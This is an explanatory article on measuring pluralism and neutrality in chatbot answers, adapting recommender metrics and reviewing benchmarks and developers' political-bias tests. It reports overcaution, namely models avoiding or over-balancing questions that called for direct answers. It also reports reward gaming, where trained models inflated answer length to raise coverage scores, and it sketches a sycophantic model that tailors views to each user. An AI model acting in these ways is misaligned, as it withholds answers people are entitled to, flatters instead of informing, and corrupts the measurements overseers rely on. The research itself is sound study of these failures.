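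A single answer of this kind cannot reach a target of equal shares, because the first view always counts most. Even an answer that set out all five views would be 0.26 away from the target, whatever their order. A model could reach it over several answers by changing the order each time.

Whether any of this applies to prose depends on how people read it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking and other behavioural studies showing that attention falls as people move down a list of results, and they analyse methods for building a calibrated list when this happens. But the items in a list of results are separate, so people can skip the tenth and still fully understand the first. The paragraphs of an answer may depend on one another, and a four-paragraph answer is short enough to finish.

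*RADio* uses the steeper discount because visitors to a scrolling news site look at only a few of the many items. It describes the gentler discount as better suited to searches, where people have a particular question and are more willing to read on. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is more like a person searching.

Attention might even rise towards the end of an answer. Chatbots often finish with a conclusion, and a hurried reader may go straight to it. If the last view had the most influence and the first the least, the weights would have to be reversed, and the scores of 0.11 and 0.47 would swap. A tester could find out by asking people which views they remember after reading an answer, and could use the results as weights. Without such data, it is safest to report the score both with and without a discount. In *RADio-*, Vrijenhoek also advises using rank weights only if the order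 has some meaning.

### Repeating the same view

A rank discount doesn't deal with repetition. An answer may devote its first paragraph to bullying and its second to exam results but argue for the whole-day ban in both. Search researchers face the same problem when several documents cover one subtopic. One of their solutions is alpha-nDCG, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2008. It gives less credit each time a subtopic reappears:

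Score before normalization = Σ gainₖ ÷ log₂(k + 1)

Here k is the position of a paragraph. The paragraph's gain is 1 for each view that appears for the first time and (1 − α)ᵐ for each view that has already appeared in m paragraphs. α is often set to 0.5, so a view's second appearance counts half as much as its first. If four paragraphs present views A, A, B and C in that order, the score is 1 + 0.32 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.25. For A, B, C and D, it is 2.56. Normalization divides each score by the best possible score, which is also 2.56 if each paragraph can contain only one view, so the two answers score 0.88 and 1.

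Calibration can rank the same two answers differently:

| Views in the four paragraphs | Alpha-nDCG | Distance from the population | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The distances count each paragraph equally. A second paragraph arguing for a whole-day ban brings the answer closer to the population's mix of views, because 40% of people hold that view. Alpha-nDCG gives the second paragraph less credit because it repeats a view, and the distance from equal shares penalizes it even more. But a tester interested in distributional pluralism may want a second paragraph on a popular view.

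Alpha-nDCG also has no target mix, so an answer with paragraphs on E, D, C and B would score the same as one on A, B, C and D. It is best understood as a version of coverage that rewards introducing new views early. Here too, the score depends on the choice of unit. If the unit is a paragraph, a single opening paragraph that named all five views in passing would earn 5 points before normalization, almost twice as many as four full paragraphs on different views.

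### Differences between users

Fragmentation measures whether people who ask the same question get the same views. The original version compares two users' lists at every depth, giving more weight to the top. *RADio* instead calculates the divergence between the two lists' rank-weighted shares and averages it over random pairs of users.

If ten people each receive one answer, Fragmentation is the same calculation as intra-list diversity, with users in place of items, so Model 1 again scores 0 and Model 2 scores 0.78. Recommender researchers usually want high intra-list diversity, whereas low Fragmentation is the goal in participatory and deliberative theory.

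Fragmentation is more informative when the tester also knows what the users believe. If four of the ten people support A, three support B, two support C and one supports D, and a sycophantic model gives each of them an argument for their own view, the answers have the same mix as Model 2's, so Fragmentation is again 0.78. But the sycophantic model always gives the same view to two users who agree and different views to two who disagree, while Model 2 has a 78% chance of giving different views to either kind of pair. Comparing the two kinds of pair would therefore show whether answers differ by chance or because of the users' opinions.

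A rank discount can make two users' answers appear to differ in content when only the order differs. With weights of 1/rank, two people who read the same four views in opposite orders would be 0.44 apart in total variation distance. A tester comparing users should leave out the discount unless readers neglect the later paragraphs.

### Emotional tone

Activation is based on the idea that emotional articles are more likely to move people to act. Vrijenhoek and colleagues estimate emotion with software that rates a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and then ignore the sign. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, partly because an emotion such as anger makes some people act and others withdraw.

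For a contested question, ignoring the sign hides which view an answer favors. An answer that describes a smartphone ban warmly, with a rating of 0.5, and the case for no restrictions coldly, with a rating of −0.5, would have the same Activation as an answer that describes both warmly, with ratings of 0.5. A tester who wants to know whether a model treats views fairly should keep the sign and compare the tone used for each view.

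Software that rates individual words could also measure an answer's subject instead of its tone. A neutral answer about phones in schools may need negative words such as "bullying" and "anxiety".

### Who gets cited

Alternative Voices was originally a ratio:

Alternative Voices = (q⁺ ÷ p⁺) ÷ (q⁻ ÷ p⁻)

Here q is the number of mentions in the recommended articles, and p is the number in all available articles. The plus sign refers to people from a minority or otherwise protected group, and the minus sign to everyone else. A ratio above 1 means the recommendations favour the protected group compared with all available articles, although the paper's explanation reverses this at one point.

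The ratio suits AI search tools, which retrieve documents before writing an answer, because those documents form a pool. If the documents mention ten disabled pupils and 40 other people, and the answer mentions one disabled pupil and eight others, the ratio is (1 ÷ 10) ÷ (8 ÷ 40), or 0.5. The tool was half as likely to carry over a mention of a disabled pupil as a mention of anyone else. A chatbot that answers without searching has no such pool. The formula also divides by zero if an answer mentions nobody outside the protected group.

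Comparing an answer with its sources can't show what the sources lack, as with the search results about zoos. Vrijenhoek notes the same weakness in news recommendation, where the measures can't detect a skewed pool of articles.

Identifying minority voices automatically is difficult too. *Recommenders with a mission* warns that software for guessing gender or ethnicity from names is unreliable and can cause harm, for example by treating gender as binary. Software can miss even politicians, and *RADio-* gives the example of a program that recognizes "Barack Obama" but not "President Obama". A language model would probably handle such cases better, but Vrijenhoek advises against using one off the shelf, arguing that people can criticize and improve a simple method they fully understand. That advice is harder to follow for free-text viewpoints, which simple methods such as matching names can't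 identify.

An answer can also mention a minority without giving its members a chance to speak. For example, "some disabled pupils need their phones, but schools can make exceptions" mentions these pupils only as a problem to be managed. Another answer might explain the pupils' case in detail without naming or quoting anyone. Alternative Voices would credit the first answer but not the second, while Representation would count the second answer's argument regardless of who made it.

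## Whose views belong in the reference, and when should an answer not balance them?

Testers have to decide whose views count before they can calculate coverage or calibration, and every source of views leaves some out.

### What each source of views leaves out

OvertonBench took its viewpoints only from English-speaking people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that models discussing free speech may favour American legal ideas and neglect other democratic traditions. OvertonBench might not reveal this, because its sample may include no group that holds the neglected views. Small samples can also miss rare opinions. If 2% of the public hold a view, there is about a 30% chance that nobody in a sample of 60 holds it.

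PluralEval uses Reddit threads, which can contain views that survey designers would not have thought of. But the threads include only the views of people who wanted to comment, and those who expect a hostile reply may keep quiet.

National surveys usually have better samples, but people using them may be tempted to treat a country as a single unit. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may reproduce a country's supposedly dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement within it. Dividing the sample into smaller groups helps only if each group still has enough people. If a survey of 1,000 people is split by four age bands, two genders and five religions, the 40 groups have an average of 25 members each. A result of 50% in a group of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

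A tester could also ask a language model to list the views, which costs almost nothing, but the list could omit the same views as the answers being tested. Shibani Santurkar, who led the study that introduced OpinionQA, says in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* that certain models often express the dominant view of some groups and underrepresent others.

Combining several sources fills some of the gaps in the list. It doesn't provide the share of people who hold each view, which calibration needs, because the number of Reddit comments in favour of a view is a poor guide to how many people hold it.

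### Groups that disappear in the total

Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they addressed and the people whose views served as the reference. Some papers fit more than one category, so the table contains 38 assignments.

| Goal | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

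None of the four assignments for Overton pluralism defines the views by country or subgroup. A sample from one country counts as a whole population unless the study compares countries or tells the model which one to represent. Wu and Bodhwani included only papers with a clear goal and real human data, so the zero counts for country and subgroup don't prove that no such research exists.

The gap matters because a view can be rare overall but common in one group. Suppose one in ten respondents to the smartphone survey has a child who uses a phone to manage a medical condition. If 40% of these parents want no restrictions (view E) and 1% of everyone else agrees, E has about 5% support overall. A 10% minimum would exclude E from the viewpoint set, even though a ban might affect these families most.

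Calibration has a similar problem, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses the opinions of two equally large groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer option A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers that choose A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A model that ignored the groups and always split its answers evenly would also match the total, but would be 0.3 away from each group. Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility and don't claim any study has found one. Still, the combined distance can never exceed the average of the groups' distances, weighted by group size. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents each group well, and testers should report the groups separately where the samples are large enough.

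### Support, evidence or expert judgement?

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has either some evidence or wide support, but neither criterion works well alone. A minimum of 10% support would admit the flat-Earth belief from Wagner and Abend's survey. Requiring evidence would exclude that belief, but evidence can't settle questions such as how much freedom a fourteen-year-old should have.

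Another option is to let experts decide. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test of political neutrality that experts helped design. The test distinguishes purely factual questions, questions about what should happen, loaded questions, open-ended questions and requests to argue for one side. Each type has its own standard, with examples of answers that pass and fail. The paper does not claim that these are the only or best definitions of neutrality, and the definitions so far cover only the American left and right.

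Experts are well placed to judge whether a question has a factual answer, but their knowledge gives them less authority over values, and someone still has to choose the experts. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "reasonable pluralism" and point out that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

Many contested questions have both factual and moral parts, and testers can apply a different criterion to each. They can use evidence to judge views on whether a smartphone ban improves exam results. Public support is a more suitable test for views on whether better results would justify the loss of freedom, because that question is about values. A good answer could include few views on the first question and many on the second.

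### When a narrow answer is right

Presenting opposing views equally can make less credible ones seem just as valid, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". If the viewpoint set includes false beliefs, an answer that gave the round Earth and the flat Earth a paragraph each would score higher on coverage than one that simply said the Earth is round. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so trying to be neutral could bring misinformation into an answer.

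Deciding which questions are factual can be hard. Fisher and colleagues use "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a difficult case for a fixed set of rules, because people may interpret the rules differently.

A narrow answer can also be right when people agree. Suppose 97% of people think pupils should be able to phone home in an emergency and 3% don't. The effective number of views is 1.1. A model that argued for each side half the time would have an effective number of 2.0, so it would score higher than the public on a diversity measure, even though its total variation distance from the public would be 0.47. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a concentrated distribution may be entirely appropriate for a population that strongly agrees.

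Fisher and colleagues tested whether models recognize questions that don't need balancing. They turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, to which they wanted direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%. A coverage score would tend to favour Claude on these questions, the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

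The results are only a rough guide to the models. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and the human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. Fisher and colleagues also call their choice of desired responses subjective. People who support a right in principle may disagree about its limits, and a pluralistic answer could be appropriate for questions about those limits.

For harmful views, the right response may depend on the question as well as the view. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to discuss a conspiracy theory when asked for the arguments for and against it, but to refuse when the question was phrased as if the theory were true, such as one asking how much longer "they" could keep it secret. A list of acceptable views can't capture this difference. But refusing could prevent members of a minority from learning about their rights, and a model that refuses requests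 from only one political side is biased overall.

### How much should each view count?

Testers who agree on the list of views can still disagree about how to weight them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the two encyclopedias' neutrality, follows Wikipedia in requiring significant viewpoints to appear "fairly and proportionally" without exaggerating fringe views. The best argument for proportional weight is that readers treat space as a sign of how seriously people take a view, so equal space can misinform them. Proportional weight also treats people equally, since each person adds the same amount to the weight of their view. But the requirement doesn't specify which population to use, and the proportions among experts may be very different from those among the public.

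Supporters of equal weight can reply that popularity is not a reason to believe something, and that votes for women were once a minority cause. They can add that someone who is still deciding needs the strongest case for each position. Equal weight also fits the moral argument for neutrality that Fisher and colleagues describe, which is that all viewpoints deserve equal respect. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on which views are listed.

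One reason to give minorities extra weight, as critical theorists of democracy advocate for news, is that people don't hear all views equally often. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no action favours the stronger side. If readers have already heard the majority's arguments many times, a proportional answer preserves the majority's advantage. Another reason is that the few people who hold a view may have the most at stake, like the parents in the smartphone example.

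Rarity is a poor measure of disadvantage. Billionaires may hold unusual views on taxation, and people who believe the Earth is flat are also a minority. A tester who wants to help marginalized people therefore needs to know who holds each view, as well as how many people do.

Giving each view equal weight seems the best default when the reader is making up their mind, as long as the answer also includes how common each view is. Equal weighting makes much less sense in a summary of public opinion.

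### Is a pluralistic answer a neutral one?

A model can remain neutral by refusing to answer, but a refusal contains no views. The model could also recommend the lessons-only ban every time, as a compromise. This might look moderate to people on both sides, but the coverage of its answers would be only 0.2.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived neutrality, using the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with Model Slant, the earlier study of perceived bias. The correlation was −0.41, so models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a centrist answer may seem neutral because it omits minority views, while an answer with several perspectives may seem biased.

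Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. With a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Yet *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "proving" that pluralism can't be reduced to safe, centrist answers. The claim is right, but the example of the model that always recommends a compromise is enough to establish it, and the correlation adds little support.

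Users seem to value neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. An answer that contains every view may not persuade people who distrust it, which is a reason to measure perceived slant as well as coverage.

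A model can be near the political centre on average without writing balanced answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's election. Five often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, but a model could also reach the middle by always taking moderate positions or by arguing for each side equally often. An average position alone would not distinguish these cases.

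### Why perfect neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues object to treating the middle as neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. Their other philosophical arguments are that:

- neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility;
- doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger;
- nobody can fully know the intentions behind a decision or predict all its consequences.

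They also give technical reasons. Training data and human ratings contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer, as Model 2 does every time.

These arguments rule out complete neutrality, but not every limited form of it. A model whose answers assume that tolerance is good can still treat five views on smartphones fairly. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) attributes to Rawls a similar distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions inevitably influence what people come to believe.

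Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four of them have close counterparts among the recommender measures:

| Approximation | What it involves | Closest recommender measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer presents all reasonable views | Coverage |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers don't depend on who is asking | Low Fragmentation |
| Reflective neutrality | Answers mirror the user's own leaning | Calibration to the user's history |
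| Neutrality through diversity | Different models have different leanings | Diversity between models |

The other four are refusing to answer, avoiding the question, being open about the bias of an answer, and being open about the bias of a whole system. Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict, so two developers could both describe their models as neutral and mean opposite things. The formal definition of neutrality through diversity uses the variance between models' answers, and variance favours the extremes, as average distance does.

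ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it draw on earlier conversations, can be used to test whether it is equally neutral with all users. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked it the same election questions with memory on and off shortly before the midterms. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but a test that uses new accounts would miss it.

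### What companies' own tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model helps both political sides equally. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The test also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

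| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A dash means the post's text gives no figure. Grok 4 scored 30 points higher than Llama 4 on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views only slightly more often. Even-handedness compares two answers, so neither needs to contain more than one view. A model that wrote equally good essays for a whole-day phone ban and for no restrictions could get a perfect score without mentioning the three positions in between.

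Such requests also differ from much of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that people rarely asked Claude how to vote. They more often asked questions that could help them reach their own conclusions, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Coverage matters more for these questions than the ability to write a persuasive essay for either side.

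The choice of grader matters less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. High agreement between models also doesn't show that either judges as people would.

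Newer Claude models have scored about the same or higher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's October post gives 99% for three of its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. At 99%, the test can hardly measure further improvement, although a model could still have low coverage.

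OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring coverage. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults. One is asymmetric coverage: emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. The others are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason.

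Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults. But the test has no published list of views for each question, so the grader has to decide which perspectives are legitimate, and others can't easily examine that choice.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October 2026, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no new score.

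Both companies concentrated on American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) instead gave models pairs of legally equivalent conflicts involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of the pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tests for subtler differences, such as whether a model's tone and helpfulness stay the same when the subject changes from Obama to Reagan. Like Anthropic's test, both compare how a model treats matched cases, so a model that left out the same view every time could pass all three.

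## What happens when a model is trained or prompted to raise these scores?

Developers who can measure coverage or calibration can also try to raise it, but the score may go up without the answers representing people any better. Recommender researchers have tuned lists for diversity and calibration for many years, and their methods show what can get worse when a score rises.

### Re-ranking a list

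The usual method leaves the recommender itself unchanged. The system scores a long list of candidates for relevance, and a second step builds the final list one item at a time. Carraro and Bridge (2024), in *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models*, give the general rule. At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate with the highest value of:

λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × diversity

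The weight λ is between 0 and 1. In maximal marginal relevance, one of the earliest versions, an item's diversity score is the negative of its highest similarity to any item already on the list, so near-copies get the lowest diversity scores.

Steck's method for calibration also adds one item at a time, but it scores the whole list so far:

λ × total relevance − (1 − λ) × KL(p ‖ q̃)

Here p is the target mix and q̃ is the smoothed mix of the list.

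Suppose an AI search tool has found five passages about smartphones in schools and can use three. Passages A1, A2 and A3 argue for a whole-day ban and have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. B1 argues for a lessons-only ban and has a score of 0.6. C1 argues for letting each school decide and has a score of 0.3. λ is 0.5, and two passages have a similarity of 1 if they argue for the same view and 0 otherwise. The target is the population's mix of views. Total variation distance replaces KL divergence to keep the arithmetic short.

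| Method | Passages chosen, in order |
|---|---|
| Relevance only | A1, A2, A3 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | A1, B1, C1 |
| Calibration | A1, B1, A2 |

After picking A1, maximal marginal relevance gives A2 a score of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1 and B1 a score of 0.3, so it picks B1. It then picks C1, which scores 0.15, over A2, which scores −0.1. Calibration allows a second passage on the most popular view, so it picks A2, which brings the list's score to 1.00, over C1, which would bring it only to 0.79. With KL divergence and a smoothing weight of 0.01, calibration would pick C1 instead, because that measure penalizes missing views heavily.

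Choosing the best item at each step doesn't always produce the best list. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One looks only at the first film and wants film 1, while the other looks at both and wants film 2. Showing film 1 and then film 2 would satisfy everyone, but either film satisfies half the users at the first step, so the method may start with film 2 and fail the first type. They prove that the method always achieves at least half the best possible score for coverage, and for calibration with bounded measures such as the squared Hellinger distance. The guarantee doesn't extend to Steck's KL-based score, which can be positive or negative. In their simulations of calibration, the method's score was usually close to the best possible.

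Improving one measure can make another worse. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (*Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, 2026) applied Steck's method to a Danish newspaper, with a target of equal shares for every news category. As they strengthened the calibration, the KL divergence from this target fell from 4.87 to 0.03, but the share of candidate articles that appeared in any reader's top ten also fell, from 88% to 77%.

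Re-ranking also can't add a view that none of the candidates contains. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that when a system combines several models' outputs, no weighting can recover a perspective that every model lacks.

### Why the most useful list can be a varied one

The formulas above treat relevance and diversity as competing goals. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the conflict comes from ignoring how little of a list people use. In its model, only one type of item has any value to a given user, and the system knows only the probability of each type. If the user consumed the whole list, the best list would contain only the most likely type. But someone choosing a film for the evening watches one, so the list is worth only as much as its best item. A twentieth romance adds hardly anything to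 the first nineteen, but an action film helps if the user turns out to want action.

For Steck's user, who watches 70% romance and 30% action, the model can reproduce calibration exactly. If the values of films follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of a films grows roughly in line with ln a. The system therefore maximizes:

0.7 ln a₁ + 0.3 ln a₂

For a list of fixed length, this is highest when 70% of the films are romance. Other assumptions give other mixes. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each type's share should be proportional to the square root of its probability, which gives 60% romance and 40% action. If a few films are far better than the rest, it is better to keep searching within the most likely type, so the best list is less varied than the user's history.

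These results mostly describe long lists, and the model is deliberately simple. It doesn't include a preference for variety itself. Peng and colleagues consider this a strength, because variety emerges without such a preference.

### Does an answer have the same limit?

A word limit restricts what a language model can write, whereas Peng and colleagues' model limits what the user takes away. The two limits are similar only if the reader wants one thing from the answer, such as a single policy to adopt or the best case for a view they already lean towards.

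For such a reader, we can treat each paragraph as an item that argues for one view. If a paragraph always satisfied everyone who holds its view, the best four-paragraph answer on smartphones would cover A to D and satisfy 95% of people, which is its weighted coverage. If each paragraph instead had only a 50% chance of satisfying a person who holds its view, a second paragraph on A would satisfy another 10% of people (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). A first paragraph on C would satisfy 7.5%, and one on D 5%. The best answer would then have two paragraphs on A, one on B, and a fourth on either B or C.

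So even under a strict limit, the most useful answer is varied but needn't include every view. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to understand the disagreement. They benefit from paragraphs on views they reject, even though those paragraphs have no value in the model. The case for full coverage has to rest on that benefit.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to get more variety from a language model is to ask for it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) sampled sets of four responses to everyday requests from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion, and 30% contained one that leaned towards "survival" values, such as economic security. When they asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in one go,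 the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The prompt didn't name either kind of value, so the models could already produce these responses but rarely did by default.

This coverage is pooled across a set of responses, so someone who receives a single answer doesn't benefit directly. The variety matters more for training, because people can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. All four training methods in the study learned people's differing values better from the more varied sets. Prompting one model in this way produced better training data than sampling 21 models separately.

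*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the sameness of model answers to human raters, who tend to favour familiar text. Its prompt asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. Most of the benefit seems to come from requesting many answers together, and the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts with and without the probabilities on simple questions, allowing up to 50 answers. Adding them raised GPT-4o's coverage from 68% to 69% in one version of the prompt and reduced it from 90% to 84% in another. A small Llama model gained seven points with the first version and one point with the second.

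### Training on distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models on tasks that have many valid outputs. Each training example describes a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and then lists outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. Because the same description can precede many different outputs, the model predicts best when it gives each one a probability close to its real frequency.

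They tested the method on datasets that they had kept out of training. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers on GlobalOpinionQA:

| Model family | Base model | Standard instruction-tuned model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three model families, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. Most of its improvement over instruction-tuned models therefore comes from avoiding the damage ordinary training does. These results are based on the probabilities of the answer options, so they don't show which views the models would express in prose.

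Another test counted the distinct valid outputs among 100 attempts. The instruction-tuned Gemma model averaged 6.2 when given only a description of the task, and the Spectrum-tuned version averaged 40.5. Software could check validity in these tasks, but it can't do that for opinions. The software also counted any two outputs with different wording as distinct, so a model could raise its count on a contested question by paraphrasing.

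Models tuned this way generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often ignored precise instructions such as "In five words".

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found less collapse after training than with persona prompts. A model prompted to represent Americans gave only one answer to 11 of 193 survey questions. The corresponding part of OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned to represent different groups, gave more than one answer to every question.

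### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models directly for Overton pluralism. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a formula scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Their data came from Value Kaleidoscope, in which a language model wrote the perspectives on each situation and people reviewed them. More than half of the situations had at least one redundant perspective. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates and added new perspectives where fewer than five remained, which left 30,781 situations. The models first learned from 16,000 example answers to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the reader. They then practised on 12,000 situations. The reward has three parts:

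- Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, depending on the share of reference perspectives that the list matches.
- Uniqueness earns up to 0.3 points. The formula groups similar perspectives in the list and divides the number of groups by the number of perspectives.
- Correct formatting earns up to 0.2 points.

A small embedding model, fine-tuned to recognize duplicates, matches perspectives in the list to the references. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity is at least 0.70. Both then drop out of the matching, so one vague sentence can't count as several views. Without this rule, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

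The scores in the middle column below come from a natural language inference model that checked answers for the reference perspectives on 2,000 test situations. The last column gives overall scores on the adjusted version of OvertonBench.

| System | Reference perspectives | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
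| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, told to give several perspectives | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| *Modular Pluralism* method | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training improved every model on both tests, but the gains were much larger on situations like those used in training. The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-OSS-20B by 37% on the first test but scored well below it on the second. It had probably learned, in part, which kinds of values this dataset lists. The prompted models lacked this advantage because their instructions suggested historical, technical and economic angles, while the references were values, rights and duties.

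The adjustment to OvertonBench also changes what the score means. The judge now checks for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, without marking the answer down for including others, whereas it originally predicted how well the whole answer represented the person. Fu and colleagues argue that the original wording favours one-sided answers, and describe theirs as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. The new wording is closer to coverage as *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines it, but it also suits models trained to list perspectives. The scores don't show whether people who hold those views would feel better represented.

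### What the reward formula allows

A model could exploit gaps in the formula. The table applies the formula to four possible lists about smartphones, using the five views as references and leaving out the formatting points.

| Views in the list | Coverage points | Uniqueness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A twice, B, C, D | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
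| A twice, B, C, D and five invented views | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Coverage points rise in steps and reach their maximum at 80%, so a model could leave out a fifth view, such as E (no restrictions), every time and still get full coverage points. The reward also has no validity term, so five invented views aren't penalized. In the last row they increase the reward, because they reduce the proportion of duplicates. The formula allows all of this, but the study doesn't report that its models exploited it.

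Fu and colleagues report one case of gaming. When they removed the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer during training, which they describe as inflating length to raise coverage artificially. On situations with ten reference perspectives, the model's uniqueness score was 89.8% without the reward and 98.0% with it. The separate inference model scored the two versions almost the same, at 42.1 and 42.3, so the extra text did not cover more views. The uniqueness reward therefore acted as a length limit. The trained models' final summaries averaged between 314 and 349 tokens, compared with 784 for *Modular Pluralism*.

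### Scoring well without representing people better

| Way to raise the score | Evidence | Check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Shown during training | Length limit | Almost free, but may cut useful detail |
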